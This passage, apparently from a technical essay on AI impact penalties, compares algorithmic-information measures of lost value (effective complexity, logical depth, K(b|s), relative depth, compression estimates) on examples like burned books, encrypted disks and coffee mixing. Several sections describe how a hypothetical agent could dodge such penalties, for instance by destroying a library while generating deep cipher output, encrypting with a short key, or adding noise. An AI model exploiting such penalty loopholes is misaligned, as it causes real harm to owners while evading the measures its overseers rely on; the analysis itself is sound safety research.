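The sophistication of u is therefore at least 300,000 bits, which is nearly all the information u contains. But nobody could compute u this way, because the longest-running program of that size would outlast any physical process.

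This is true of effectively complex strings in general. The main theorem of Ay and colleagues concerns strings that meet a technical condition, as most do. If the effective complexity of such a string exceeds a certain threshold, its logical depth must be greater than any function of its Kolmogorov complexity that a short program can compute, including fast-growing ones such as a tower of exponents as high as the complexity itself. The threshold is a constant plus roughly the number of bits needed to write down the string's Kolmogorov complexity, which is about 20 for a million-bit string.

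To prove this, suppose that a near-shortest program prints x within some such time limit. A short program can list every string that programs of that length print within the limit, by running each one and stopping it when the limit is reached. This set has no more members than there are programs of that length, so picking x out of it takes about K(x) bits, which makes the set a good theory of x. Describing the set takes little more than the number K(x) and the rule for the time limit, so the effective complexity of x is below the threshold.

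Below the threshold, depth can be large or small. Incompressible strings lie just under it and are shallow. Ay and colleagues compare the sudden jump in depth to a phase transition in physics.

Antunes and colleagues prove that depth and sophistication agree to within logarithmic terms if depth is measured on a new scale, which replaces each running time with the length of the shortest program that runs for at least that long. But a very short program can count to 10¹⁵, or even to 10¹⁰⁰⁰, so any depth that a fossil or a book could have is almost zero on this scale. Sophistication therefore can't reflect the differences in depth that physical history produces.

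The effective complexities of separate objects also need not add up, even though each is a number of bits. Bédard finds that on the rescaled measure, the depth of a pair of objects is the greater of the first object's depth and the second's depth given the first. Sophistication follows a similar relation, with some distortion. Destroying one of two highly sophisticated objects might therefore hardly lower their combined sophistication, so the measure fails the requirement that a penalty grow in proportion to the loss.

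### Why the world comes out simple

Aaronson and colleagues show that sophistication almost never becomes large in a physical system with simple rules. If a short program that uses random numbers, such as a simulation of cream mixing into coffee, outputs an n-bit string x, then describing the set of all outputs about as probable as x takes only the program and about log n further bits. Since x is almost certainly a typical member of this set, its sophistication is low, however intricate it looks.

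The universe may be such a system. Suppose the laws of physics and the state just after the Big Bang take 10,000 bits to describe, and chance events supply the rest. A good theory of the present state is "run these laws for 13.8 billion years and keep the outcomes about as probable as this one". Its complexity is little more than 10,000 bits. If an agent burns down every library on Earth, the same theory with a slightly longer running time is still a good theory of the state an hour later. The effective complexity hardly changes, so the agent receives almost no penalty.

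Looking only at part of the world does not avoid this. Vereshchagin and Shen prove that if a string is typical of a simple theory, then anything a short, always-halting program computes from it is also typical of a simple theory. Such a program could extract a single book from the state of the world, given a few hundred bits of coordinates. It could also smooth away fine detail, so coarse-graining doesn't help here, although it is essential for entropy and depth.

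Gell-Mann and Lloyd knew of the problem. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2010) quotes their warning: "If we impose no other conditions, every entity would come out simple!" This is literally false, because strings such as u are exceptions, but Ay and colleagues prove a version for typical outputs of stationary processes, which are random processes whose statistics do not change over time. If the tolerance is a fixed fraction of the string's length n, such as 1%, almost every sufficiently long output has an effective complexity of about log n.

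The proof uses the theory "all strings of this length that the Lempel-Ziv algorithm compresses below a certain size". Lempel-Ziv is the basis of common compression software. The only information this theory contains about the specific process is how compressible its output is, yet for long outputs the theory comes within the tolerance. The result holds even if the process is so complicated that no program can compute its probabilities. Effective complexity therefore does not reliably reflect the complexity of whatever produced an object.

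### Testing the premises

The argument about the universe assumes that it began in a simple state. Aaronson and colleagues describe the early universe as a smooth, hot plasma, which fits this assumption, though nobody knows its exact state. If it contained vast hidden structure, the present state could have high effective complexity.

Even so, effective complexity would give little protection, because the burned-book puzzle arises here too. Under reversible laws, a short program can convert the exact state before a fire into the exact state after it, and back again. By the theorem of Vereshchagin and Shen, the simplest good theories of the two states can then differ in complexity by little more than the length of that program. The assumption of a simple start therefore matters only if the designer smooths the states first, because smoothing cannot be reversed.

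The argument also depends on the outcome being typical, and chance might occasionally produce an atypical one. Vereshchagin and Shen bound the probability of this. For any random process that a program can simulate, the probability of an output with no adequate theory of α bits or fewer is at most about 2^(−α), multiplied by factors that depend on the lengths of the output and the program. Once α is large enough to outweigh these factors, every ten extra bits lower the bound by a factor of about a thousand.

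The explanation is attributed to the mathematician Leonid Levin. A string with no simple theory contains a great deal of information about which programs eventually halt, and a random process is very unlikely to produce much information about any particular fixed sequence. Vitányi reports that Kolmogorov questioned whether such strings could occur in nature.

### Limiting the computing time

Aaronson and colleagues suggest limiting the running time of both the program that generates the set and the program that picks out x. The theory "run the laws of physics and keep the equally probable outcomes" would no longer qualify, because computing it means working through an immense number of possible histories. They also note that only time-limited versions of the measure can be computed. According to Antunes and colleagues, Gell-Mann and Lloyd also suggested limiting the time a theory may take.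 Epiplexity, a later measure, is defined for an observer with limited computing power.

Suppose a theory of a novel has to run within a day on an ordinary computer. English cannot be derived from the laws of physics in that time, so the theory has to include the vocabulary and grammar directly. If this takes 300,000 bits, the novel's time-limited effective complexity is 300,000 bits, and it falls to almost nothing when the book burns. However, the value now depends on the time limit, and with a long enough limit everything counts as simple again.

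A time limit also leaves most of the text unprotected. If the novel's shortest description is 2 million bits, the 1.7 million bits outside the theory pick the novel out from all the texts that fit the theory. The measure counts these bits as random detail, although they include the plot. An agent could replace the novel with grammatical nonsense that fits the theory equally well, and might receive no penalty.

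Antunes and colleagues describe another way to exclude unwanted theories. The simplest good set for a string often contains information about which programs halt, and it can be hard to see such a set as a cleaned-up version of the string. Some researchers therefore require that the set be computable from the string by a short program that halts on every input. Under this rule sophistication can be much larger, and in some experiments random processes produce highly sophisticated strings with non-negligible probability. This weakens the argument that physical systems can never score high, but it does not show that books score higher than ashes.

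### Choosing which regularities count

Gell-Mann and Lloyd's own remedy is to constrain which theories qualify. Ay and colleagues give two reasons to do this. First, a scientist may consider some feature of the data too important to leave to chance. For example, someone explaining why the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, is about 1/137 will accept only theories that predict a value close to this. Second, the scientist may already know something about the process, such as the temperature and total energy of a gas in a container. In both cases fewer theories qualify, so effective complexity rises or stays the same.

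But a simple constraint cannot add much to effective complexity. Ay and colleagues extend their theorem about the depth threshold to theories with constraints, and the threshold rises by the length of the constraint's description. For an object that is not astronomically deep, constraints therefore raise effective complexity by at most about that length, provided the tolerance is wide enough to allow for it. To make a library count for a billion bits, a designer would have to supply constraints about a billion bits long, which is close to listing what to protect, as in Armstrong and Levinstein's scheme of describing the world by billions of quantities.

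Philosophers have debated whether this makes the measure subjective. McAllister (2003), in *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content*, argues that an object has no unique effective complexity. For a set of observations, the value depends on the investigators' practical and intellectual interests. For a string with no physical meaning, the value is close to zero, equal to the string's Kolmogorov complexity, or arbitrary, depending on the rule for choosing the regular part. McAllister concludes that effective complexity is unsuitable as a measure of information content.

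Céspedes and Fuentes (2020), in *Effective Complexity: In Which Sense is It Informative?*, accept that the value is not unique, but argue that one could in principle find a unique value once the context is properly defined. Effective complexity then gives information about the investigation as well as the object. This is a reasonable defence of the concept in science, where investigators can state their interests. It is less useful to the designer of an impact penalty, because defining the context would mean saying which regularities matter, which a general deviation measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

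### Instability and coarse sophistication

Sophistication can also change abruptly with the tolerance. Antunes and colleagues prove that for infinitely many strings, raising the tolerance from c to c plus a fixed multiple of log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. If c is 1,000, log c is only about 10, but the sophistication of such a string a million bits long would fall by at least 750,000 bits. An error in K(x) has the same effect as a change in the tolerance, since the definition uses only their sum. Any real estimate of K(x) could be wrong by far more than this increase in tolerance, so an agent might detect a catastrophe when nothing had happened, or miss a real one.

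The computer scientists Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed a repair called coarse sophistication, which makes each bit of tolerance cost one bit:

csoph(x) = the smallest value of soph_c(x) + c, over all c

Suppose a string has a sophistication of 900,000 bits at a tolerance of 10, but only 100,000 at a tolerance of 50. Its coarse sophistication is then at most 100,050 bits. If the drop came at a tolerance of 60 instead, this bound would rise by only 10 bits.

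Ay and colleagues define coarse effective complexity in the same way and show that it cannot exceed about half the string's length. If K(x) is less than n/2, the theory that contains only x takes less than n/2 bits to state. If K(x) is more than n/2, the theory that allows every string of length n takes very few bits to state, and its total information exceeds K(x) by less than n/2. Some strings come close to this limit, but for typical long outputs of a stationary process, coarse effective complexity is smaller than any fixed fraction of the length. The coarse definition therefore removes the sudden jumps, but physical objects still don't score high.

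It does not make the measure computable either. In *m-sophistication*, Bauwens (2010) proves that no program can steadily approach every string's coarse sophistication from above or from below, even with an allowed error almost as large as the value itself. Kolmogorov complexity is easier to work with, because each better compression gives a tighter upper bound. Aaronson and colleagues point out that estimating sophistication involves two linked searches, one for the best set and one for the shortest way to pick out the string within it.

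### Verdicts on the six changes

The first column of the table is for measuring the state of the whole room, with any theory allowed. The second is for measuring only the altered object, after smoothing, with a limit on how long theories can run. The last is for the case where a designer has imposed constraints on which texts exist and which files their owners can open.

| Change | Any theory | Limited running time | Constraints on texts and files |
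|---|---|---|---|
| Burning the only copy of a book | Almost unchanged | Falls | Falls by about the compressed length of the text |
| Burning one of a thousand copies | Almost unchanged | Falls by the same amount | Almost unchanged |
| Reshuffling a shuffled deck | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Moving furniture | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
| Warming the air by one degree | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |
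| Encrypting a disk and destroying the key | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged | Falls by about the compressed length of the files |

Effective complexity deals well with noise. Both orders of the deck are typical of the theory "any order of 52 cards". Warming the air changes one number in a theory of the gas, and moving the furniture changes a few coordinates. But if any theory is allowed, the measure gives all six changes nearly the same score, close to zero, so the penalty has no effect on the agent.

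Limiting the running time lets effective complexity detect the burning of a book, but not whether the book was the last copy or a duplicate. Measuring a whole library would account for duplicates. However, a theory of the library needs to include English vocabulary and grammar only once, so losing the only copy of one book would remove just the regularities peculiar to that book.

The disk shows that it matters which computation has a time limit. A good theory of the encrypted disk is "files like these, encrypted with some key", which runs quickly and is hardly longer than the theory of the original files. Nobody without the key could discover that this theory fits, but the definition requires only that a good theory exist. It would register the owner's loss only if the time limit also covered the search for the theory.

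## Measuring what was lost instead of how much complexity remains

Penalties on falls in logical depth or effective complexity score the baseline state b and the actual state s separately, then subtract one score from the other. An agent can therefore destroy something valuable and restore the score by creating something worthless. A deviation measure based on how hard it would be to recover b from s can avoid this.

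### The substitution problem

Suppose a library has a logical depth of 10¹⁸ steps. The slow growth law prevents an agent from creating that much depth quickly, but a computer that performs 10¹² steps a second needs about twelve days. The agent could repeatedly apply a cipher to its own output, store a long record of the results, and burn the library. If the calculation has no shortcut, the record is as deep as the library was, so the agent receives no penalty.

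Other totals are even easier to restore. Bennett considers measuring organization by mutual information, the number of bits saved by describing two parts of an object together instead of separately. He rejects it because the matching surfaces of smashed glass, which he counts as shallow, share a great deal of mutual information. A crack one metre long in a pane four millimetres thick runs through roughly 4 × 10¹⁶ atomic sites. At one bit per site, that is about two million times the information in a library of 10,000 books. An agent penalized for lowering total mutual information could therefore burn the library and avoid the penalty by cracking a window.

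For Kolmogorov complexity, a formula shows where the fault comes from. Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, discuss two ways to measure the thermodynamic cost of turning one string into another, which agree to within a logarithmic term:

K(b) − K(s) ≈ K(b|s) − K(s|b)

K(b|s) is the information in b that is missing from s, and K(s|b) is the information in s that was not in b. A penalty on the fall in total complexity subtracts the second from the first, so it gives the agent credit for any new information. If the agent overwrites a novel of 2 million bits with the results of 2 million coin tosses, both terms are about 2 million bits and they cancel. Penalizing only K(b|s) removes this credit.

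### Missing information and the work of rebuilding

The simplest measure of this kind is

d(s, b) = K(b|s)

the length of the shortest program that outputs b when given s. The program can use anything that survives in s. If an agent burns one of a thousand copies of a book, the program can copy the text from another, so it needs only a few dozen bits to say which book goes where. If the agent adds a book to a library, the program only has to leave it out again, so creating things costs almost nothing.

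K(b|s) also grows in proportion to the loss. *An Algorithmic Approach to Emergence* (Bédard and Bergeron, 2022) states the chain rule, by which the complexity of a pair x and y is about K(x) + K(y|x). Burning two unrelated records of 10 million bits each therefore scores about 20 million. If the second record is a revised edition of the first, its loss adds only the complexity of the revisions to the score.

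Information distance takes the larger of the two conditional complexities:

E(s, b) = max{K(b|s), K(s|b)}

Bennett and colleagues prove that this is, to within a logarithmic term, the length of the shortest program that converts either state into the other. For two unrelated random strings of equal length, the program can list the positions where they differ, and the same list works in both directions. Apart from small error terms, information distance is symmetric, and a detour through a third object never shortens it, as with ordinary distance. Symmetry is a drawback in an impact penalty because filling a blank notebook with new poems would be penalized as much as erasing them, whereas K(b|s) penalizes only the erasure.

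Neither quantity takes computing time into account. Relative depth does:

depth_c(b|s) = the shortest running time of any program that outputs b from s and is at most K(b|s) + c bits long

As before, c is the significance level. K(b|s) is how much information someone would need to add to s to recover b, and relative depth is how much computation they would still have to do once they had that information. Any program takes some time just to write out b, so only the time beyond that indicates lost work.

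Relative depth still counts the library as lost when the results of the repeated cipher replace it, because those results don't help reconstruct it. Bédard shows that if x is shallow and y is deep, then y must be deep relative to x. But two shallow objects can also be deep relative to one another. Bennett's example starts with a deep string and a string of coin tosses. Combining them bit by bit, with a 1 wherever they differ, gives a third string that looks as random as the coin tosses. If an owner keeps the two random-looking strings on separate disks, each disk is shallow, so wiping one does not lower its depth. But the two strings together quickly yield the deep string, and the erased string is deep relative to the one that remains.

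These definitions are published, but no published impact penalty seems to use K(b|s), information distance or relative depth. The damage scores in the rest of this section follow from the definitions and illustrative figures, not from experiments. Bennett and colleagues had pattern recognition and the thermodynamics of computing in mind, and *Similarity as Thermodynamic Work* (2025) interprets K(y|x) as reversible work.

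Published impact penalties use other distances. Armstrong (2017) suggests penalizing large deviations in a huge list of variables, much as in the "twenty billion questions" scheme. *All's Well That Ends Well* bases penalties on a distance between states, tests them in gridworlds, and proves that their size depends only on the agent's final impact. Arbital comes closest to information distance. It considers a distance between outcomes "in any way of modeling the world", but does not define that distance by program length.

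### Furniture, air, a parish register and a table of primes

Four examples show how missing information and lost work come apart.

The first is moved furniture. To put a piece back, a program needs the piece's old position and angle. In a room five metres square, a position to the nearest millimetre takes about 25 bits and an angle to the nearest degree about 8. Ten pieces take about 330 bits, plus some fixed instructions. The program is short and runs quickly, so both K(b|s) and relative depth are small.

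The air in the room, by contrast, soon reaches a state that is almost useless for working out the old one, because collisions magnify differences too small to record at any realistic resolution. Resolution matters here because Zurek (1989), in *Algorithmic randomness and physical entropy*, defines the complexity of a physical state only up to an assumed resolution. If the room were perfectly isolated and its exact state were available, a short program could run the laws of physics backwards, as in the burned-book puzzle.

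Fifty cubic metres of air have an entropy of about 4 × 10²⁸ bits, or 34 bits per molecule, so K(b|s) is about that large. But the relative depth is low, because the shortest program has to contain nearly all of the old state, and a program that simply prints that state is therefore short enough to count. Relative depth thus rightly excludes the movement of the molecules.

Suppose an agent burns the only copy of a parish register with 10,000 births. If the dates, names and parents in each entry contain 50 bits that nobody could predict from other sources, K(b|s) is about 500,000 bits. The children's sexes account for about 10,000 of those bits, since each is close to a coin toss.

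The register's relative depth is as low as the air's, because a program that contains the entries can print them immediately. But losing the register is still a real loss, and no amount of computing can recover the entries. Bennett uses the term "frozen accidents" for the parts of a genome that could just as well have turned out differently, and a register of births consists almost entirely of such accidents.

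Like the digits of π, a table of all the primes below a billion has a short description, consisting of a short program and about 30 bits for the limit. A computer can produce this table in seconds, and Antunes and colleagues classify strings as non-deep if a program can compute them efficiently.

A harder table would list, for every whole number n up to a million, the first prime above n × 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. If each entry takes ten minutes to find, the whole table takes 19 years on one computer. Storing only the gap between each starting number and its prime takes about 16 bits per entry, so a program that contains the answers is about 16 million bits long, far too long to count as near-shortest. If no short program finds the primes much faster, the table has a high relative depth. K(b|s) is still only a few hundred bits, because a short program can produce the table again, given enough time.

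| Change | K(b\|s), in bits | Relative depth | Can anyone restore it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture moves | About 330 | Low | Yes, in minutes |
| Air molecules move | 4 × 10²⁸ | Low | No, but nobody needs to |
| The only parish register burns | 500,000 | Low | No |
| The harder table of primes burns | A few hundred | High | Yes, after 19 years of computing |

Relative depth protects things that work could restore, such as the table of primes, but misses unique records such as the register. K(b|s) protects the register, but rates the movement of the air as about 10²³ times worse than the register's loss. Adding the two measures would cover both the register and the primes. But the designer would have to choose how many computing steps count as one bit, and the air would still outweigh everything else.

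Coarse-graining by averaging over regions small enough to preserve handwriting can remove the air's contribution to K(b|s), but not noise on the same scale as the records. If an agent burns a notebook that someone filled with 500,000 coin tosses, K(b|s) is the same as for the register and the relative depth is just as low.

Unlike the coin tosses, the register shares information with gravestones, census returns and people's memories, but that shared information survives the fire. If a census lists half of the facts in the register, K(b|s) falls to about 250,000 bits. The other half exists nowhere else, and no measure based only on the length and running time of programs can distinguish it from a notebook of coin tosses.

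### The lost key

Both measures fail on the encrypted disk for another reason. When an agent encrypts a disk and destroys the 256-bit key, a program that recovers the files needs only the key and a decryption routine. If a copy of the decryption software survives, K(b|s) is little more than 256 bits. The owner has lost everything on the disk, yet the score is lower than the 330 bits for moving the furniture. The program also runs quickly, so relative depth appears low too.

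In the burned-book puzzle, the text survives in details that nobody can observe. Here the owner can read every bit of s but still cannot find the key. K(b|s) measures only the length of the shortest program that produces b from s, not how hard that program is to find.

Information distance has the same weakness by design. Bennett and colleagues prove that if any distance in a very broad class places two objects close together, information distance does too, to within a constant. This is useful in pattern recognition because no similarity goes unnoticed, but in a measure of damage it means that two states count as close even if nobody can find the similarity between them. Bennett and colleagues stress that their results ignore computing time completely, since otherwise they would conflict with the idea of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

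The score depends heavily on the choice of cipher. Suppose the files take 10¹² bits to describe and the agent encrypts them with a random key as long as the files. The encrypted data then give no information about the contents, so K(b|s) is about 10¹² bits. The owner is no worse off than with the 256-bit key, but the score is about four billion times higher. An agent trying to avoid the penalty would use the short key.

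Limiting the running time of the program would not help, because a program that already contains the key is fast.

### Cryptic objects

*What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* names this kind of difficulty. Bennett calls an object cryptic if it is computationally hard to find a near-shortest program for the object from the object itself, which means that all its near-shortest programs are deep relative to it. He adds that original messages should be cryptic relative to their encrypted versions if unlimited computing could break the cipher but feasible computing could not. The encrypted disk is such a case. Almost all wrong keys produce gibberish, so the encrypted data determine the original files, but nobody can work out what they are.

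Bennett and colleagues describe a similar gap in thermodynamics. Erasing an unknown bit releases at least a certain amount of heat. A hypothetical demon that erases a long run of digits of π without recognizing them must release that much heat for every bit. If it recognizes the digits, it can reverse the calculation that produces them and erase them while releasing hardly any heat. A short description reduces the heat released only if the demon can find it, and no general rule limits how long the search may take.

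Relative depth can detect the lost key at some significance levels. A program could leave out the key and try every possible key until the output looked like ordinary files. If the test for ordinary files takes 100 bits to state, this program is 156 bits shorter than the one that contains the key. At a significance level of 50 bits, the program with the key is too long to count, and the relative depth is the time needed for about 2²⁵⁵ trials. At a level of 300 bits, the program with the key counts, and the relative depth falls to the time needed to decrypt the disk.

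A designer could not rely on the lower level, because a difference of 156 bits is far smaller than the few thousand bits that depend on the choice of computer. At any level high enough to be robust, both measures show almost no loss.

This argument assumes that nobody can break the cipher. Bennett mentions one-way functions with the caveat "if they exist", and nobody has proved that they do. If someone found a fast way to compute the key from the encrypted data, the files would no longer be cryptic. The low scores would then be correct, because the owner could recover everything. Unless the cipher is broken, a measure of the owner's loss has to count the work of finding the program as well as the work of running it.

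### Verdicts on the six changes

All six changes disturb the air. When states are described in the finest detail, this gives each change a score of at least 4 × 10²⁸ bits on K(b|s), so the penalty could not affect which one the agent chose. The table therefore assumes a coarse-graining that averages out molecular motion but preserves print, cards and data. It also assumes that the shortest description of the book's text is 2 million bits, and that relative depth has a robust significance level.

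| Change | K(b\|s), in bits | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Burning the only copy of a book | About 2 million | High only if the book holds the results of long work that survive nowhere else |
| Burning one of a thousand copies | A few dozen | Low |
| Reshuffling a shuffled deck | About 226 | Low |
| Moving furniture | About 330 | Low |
| Warming the air by one degree | A few, for the old temperature | Low |
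| Encrypting a disk and destroying the key | About 256 | Low |

K(b|s) clearly distinguishes the two books without requiring the designer to supply goals or constraints that mention books. Logical depth and effective complexity could not distinguish them without that help. Relative depth also treats the duplicate correctly, since a program can copy the text from another copy of the book. But it may miss the loss of the only copy, because a novel full of invented detail is closer to the parish register than to the table of primes.

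The deck scores low on K(b|s) only because it is small. Each additional deck the agent reshuffles adds 226 bits, so reshuffling about 9,000 decks would incur the same penalty as burning the only copy of the book.

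## Estimating complexity with compression programs

K(b|s) distinguishes the two burned books, but no agent can compute it. K(x), sophistication and logical depth are also uncomputable. Researchers usually estimate these quantities by compressing a file and recording its compressed size or the time it takes to decompress. Such estimates are useful in an impact penalty only if their errors are small and hard for an agent to cause on purpose.

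### What a program can compute

A program can approach K(x) from above but not from below. In *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, Vitányi (2020) describes running every program up to about the length of x for t steps and noting the length of the shortest one that has printed x and halted. As t grows, this estimate falls until it reaches K(x), but nobody can tell when that has happened, because a shorter program that prints x may still be running. However large t is, the estimate is still too high for infinitely many strings.

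A compressor gives a quick upper limit of the same kind. But a penalty on the fall in complexity subtracts one upper limit from another, and the difference is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true fall. Suppose an agent lowers the true complexity of a disk from 2 million bits to 1.9 million. If the compressor overestimates the first figure by 10% and the second by 20%, the estimate rises from 2.2 million to 2.28 million. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) uses such a difference to compare a system's output when its regulator is on and when it is off, much as an impact penalty compares the world with and without the agent's action. It uses the same compressor for both and looks for a gap that persists across many tasks. An agent about to burn a book can't check whether the gap persists, because it has only one case.

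Aaronson and colleagues tried to estimate sophistication with a published algorithm that builds a codebook of frequent symbols and measures its size. On their simulations of coffee and cream, the results were noisy and showed no clear trend, possibly because the algorithm ignores that the data are two-dimensional.

Estimating logical depth requires a near-shortest program and its running time, and finding a shorter program can raise or lower the estimate. Suppose the best known program for a string has 1,000 bits and runs for a minute. Finding a 900-bit program that runs for a year raises the estimate, and then finding an 800-bit program that runs for a second lowers it. A good estimate of sophistication would not help, because converting it into a running time requires an uncomputable function, as *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) explains.

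### What compressors find and miss

Gzip and many other compressors use the LZ77 algorithm, which replaces a repeated passage with a pointer to an earlier occurrence. To save time, it searches only a limited window of recent data. In *The information-theoretic complexity of differentiable functions*, Ruijgrok (2026) compressed a curve with two matching halves. The second half added almost nothing to the file when the whole curve fitted in the window, but doubled the file's size once the curve was much longer than the window.

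Gzip only detects repetition within a window of 32,768 bytes, and a book of a million characters is about 30 times as long. Two copies of the book therefore compress to about twice the size of one, so burning a duplicate reduces the compressed size by about as much as burning the only copy. Compressors such as LZMA have much larger windows and avoid this problem for any collection that fits inside the window.

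Vitányi assumes that natural data consist mainly of regularities that a good compressor can find, and contain nothing like the digits of π. If so, the compressed size is not much larger than K(x). *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior* (2022) predicts that compression will give reasonable estimates for systems with little computing power and poor ones for systems that produce many pseudorandom patterns. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), however, argues that finding repeated passages is a different task from approximating Kolmogorov complexity. Vitányi's assumption is doubtful for a computer's disk, which holds encrypted files and the output of all kinds of programs.

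Estimates based on Lempel-Ziv can also be too low. *Revisiting entropy and entropy-related magnitudes of a symbolic sequence and their estimation* (2026) describes a test in which most blocks of symbols had too few chances to recur. The estimate was only 55–80% of the true entropy.

Compression programs also overestimate the complexity of small objects, because they add a fixed overhead to every file. Gzip adds 18 bytes, or 144 bits, while the order of a deck of cards takes only 226 bits to record. For very short strings, some researchers instead run huge numbers of tiny programs and count how often each string comes out, since strings with short programs should appear more often. Vitányi objects that the theorem behind this method holds only up to a constant far larger than 100 bits, while the complexities in question are probably below 20 bits.

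### The coffee automaton

Compressed size, like K(x), is highest for random states, as *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA* (2025) notes. Aaronson and colleagues therefore use apparent complexity, the compressed size of a smoothed state. They tested it on a simulated cup of coffee, a square grid with n cells on each side. At the start, cream fills the top half and coffee the bottom half. They used two rules for mixing:

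- In the interacting model, each cell holds one particle. At each step the program picks two neighbouring cells with different contents and swaps them.
- In the non-interacting model, a cell can hold any number of cream particles. At each step every cream particle moves one cell in a random direction.

"Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems: The Coffee Automaton" smooths a grid of simulated coffee and cream by replacing each cell's value with the average over a small square around it, then rounding the result to "mostly coffee", "mixed" or "mostly cream". It uses the gzipped size of the smoothed grid as the apparent complexity and the compressed size of the original grid as an estimate of entropy.

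Entropy rose in both models and stayed high, while apparent complexity rose and then fell. Peak complexity grew in proportion to n, the width of the cup, and maximum entropy grew with n², the number of particles. The time to reach peak complexity also grew with n².

Part of this peak came from the rounding. In a half-mixed cup the shade changes gradually from top to bottom, so some row must lie on the border between two categories. Tiny random differences split that row's cells between the two, and gzip has to record the irregular pattern. Aaronson and colleagues therefore increased the number of categories from three to seven and changed any cell within one category of its row's majority to match the majority. The peak disappeared in the non-interacting model but remained in the interacting one.

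They had also proved that the non-interacting cup never becomes complex. With many independent particles, each region's shade stays close to its expected value, which a program can calculate from the cup's width in cells, n, and the number of steps, t. The smoothed grid's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore at most about log₂ n + log₂ t plus a constant. For a cup 100 cells wide after 10,000 steps, the two logarithms add up to about 20 bits.

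Days after the paper appeared, the probability theorist Brent Werness found that its result for the interacting model was wrong, and Aaronson and colleagues published a correction. A theorem from 2009 implies that apparent complexity stays low in this model too, and the remaining peak was probably speckle that their adjustment had failed to remove. They still defend the measure and suggest testing it on a tendril of cream whose tip moves at random. In *The Coffee Automaton*, MathisFederico reproduced the interacting model's curves but found no rise in the non-interacting model. This replication started from the original code, so it does not count against the correction.

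Ruijgrok's simpler version of the cup shows how compressed size can rise while Kolmogorov complexity stays low. The cup has 20 layers and 12 possible shades, and Ruijgrok measures its complexity by counting the runs of equal shade from top to bottom. There are 2 runs at the start, 12 at the peak and 1 after complete mixing. But the 12 runs are the steps of a smooth gradient, which a short program can calculate from the diffusion equation.

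Apparent complexity is low both when coffee and cream are separate and when they are fully mixed, so stirring or separating a half-mixed cup lowers it. Similarly, an agent could lower the apparent complexity of a desk covered in papers by filing them or by shredding them, so a damage penalty based on that drop would discourage both.

Jacobus (2026), in *Finding the Edge of Chaos in a Ferromagnet*, avoids smoothing by comparing a grid with two rearranged versions of itself. Let ρ be the grid's compressed size as a fraction of its original size. Shuffling the cells at random gives ρ_shuffle, and sorting them by colour gives ρ_sort. The structural complexity is then

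C = √[(ρ_shuffle − ρ) · (ρ − ρ_sort)]

which is low for both random and simply ordered grids. Jacobus tested it on the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that tend to align with their neighbours. When cold, nearly all point the same way, and when hot, they point at random. At a critical temperature in between, they form clusters of every size, and C peaked there with all three compressors tested. Two of these read the grid row by row and miss vertical patterns, which probably explains their narrower peaks.

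However, a high C does not guarantee interesting structure. With an ideal compressor, a grid that is half blank and half filled by coin tosses has a ρ of 0.5, a ρ_shuffle of 0.81 and a ρ_sort of almost zero, so its C is 0.39. The maximum for a grid with the same share of each colour is 0.41. An agent could therefore get close to the maximum score by blanking half of a picture and filling the rest with noise.

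### Decompression time as a stand-in for depth

A compressed file resembles a short program for the original, so its decompression time might indicate logical depth. In *Image Characterization and Classification by Physical Complexity*, Zenil, Delahaye and Gaucherel (2010) tested this on 56 black-and-white images of 600 by 600 pixels, including faces, handwriting, microprocessors, fractals, blank images and random dots. They saved each image in PNG format, which is based on LZ77, and used two optimizing programs to shrink the files by a further 10 to 20%.

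The times were fractions of a second, so other activity on the computer could easily distort them. Zenil and colleagues turned off background services, warmed up the processor with a trial run and cleared the cache after each measurement. They averaged at least 30 runs, each with the images in a different order.

The images fell into eight groups with clearly different decompression times. Microprocessors, faces, cities, engines and fractals took longest. Random images took less time than all the others except blank ones, although they had some of the largest compressed files. This is the order one would expect from logical depth, and the times did not correlate significantly with compressed size.

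The differences in decompression time were small, though. The largest compressed file was 160 times the size of the smallest, but the longest decompression took only 2.46 times as long as the shortest. This is because each instruction in a compressed file either writes a symbol or copies earlier ones, so decompression time can't exceed a fixed multiple of the output's length, whatever the image's history.

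Under the slow growth law, a fast process like decompression can't create much depth. A deep picture's compressed file must therefore already be almost as deep as the picture, and the decompression time covers only the last, quick step of the picture's history.

The ranking also depends on the compressor. In an earlier test, Zenil and colleagues used a toy program that recorded only run lengths. Adding white blocks to a random image made it faster to decompress, so the most random images took longest, which is the opposite of what logical depth requires. With PNG, the same additions made no significant difference. The high rank of the fractals is also doubtful, since short programs can draw many fractals quickly.

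Compression programs clearly fail on the digits of π. A million digits stored as text take up a million bytes. Because only ten characters occur, a compressor can reduce the file to about 415,000 bytes, but it finds no other regularity. A million random digits would compress to about the same size and take about as long to decompress. The file size therefore doesn't reflect how short a program for π can be, and the decompression time doesn't reflect the arithmetic that program has to do. Decompression time can reflect an object's depth only if the compressor finds the slow program that generates the object, which compressors that look for repeated passages never do.

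Derivation depth is a newer stand-in that does not use compression. It counts the steps in the longest chain from a set of stored facts to a new one. *Information Physics of Intelligence* (2025) proves that this depth is computable if a program can list the facts from which each fact directly follows. *Derivation Depth as an Information Metric* (2026) proves that, under further assumptions, derivation depth is proportional to logical depth given the stored facts. This measure could work for software, where records often show which files came from which, but nobody has such a record for a novel.

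### Normalized compression distance

Information distance also has a practical form. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi, in *Clustering by Compression*, write C(x) for the compressed size of x and C(xy) for the compressed size of x followed by y. They define the normalized compression distance as

NCD(x, y) = [C(xy) − min{C(x), C(y)}] / max{C(x), C(y)}

Suppose two books compress to 300 kilobytes each and to 590 kilobytes when compressed together. Their distance is (590 − 300)/300, or 0.97, so having one book barely helps to compress the other. The distance between two identical books should be close to zero. Cilibrasi and Vitanyi used this distance to group 24 species by their mitochondrial DNA, and the groups agreed with accepted biology even though the program was given no information about genetics.

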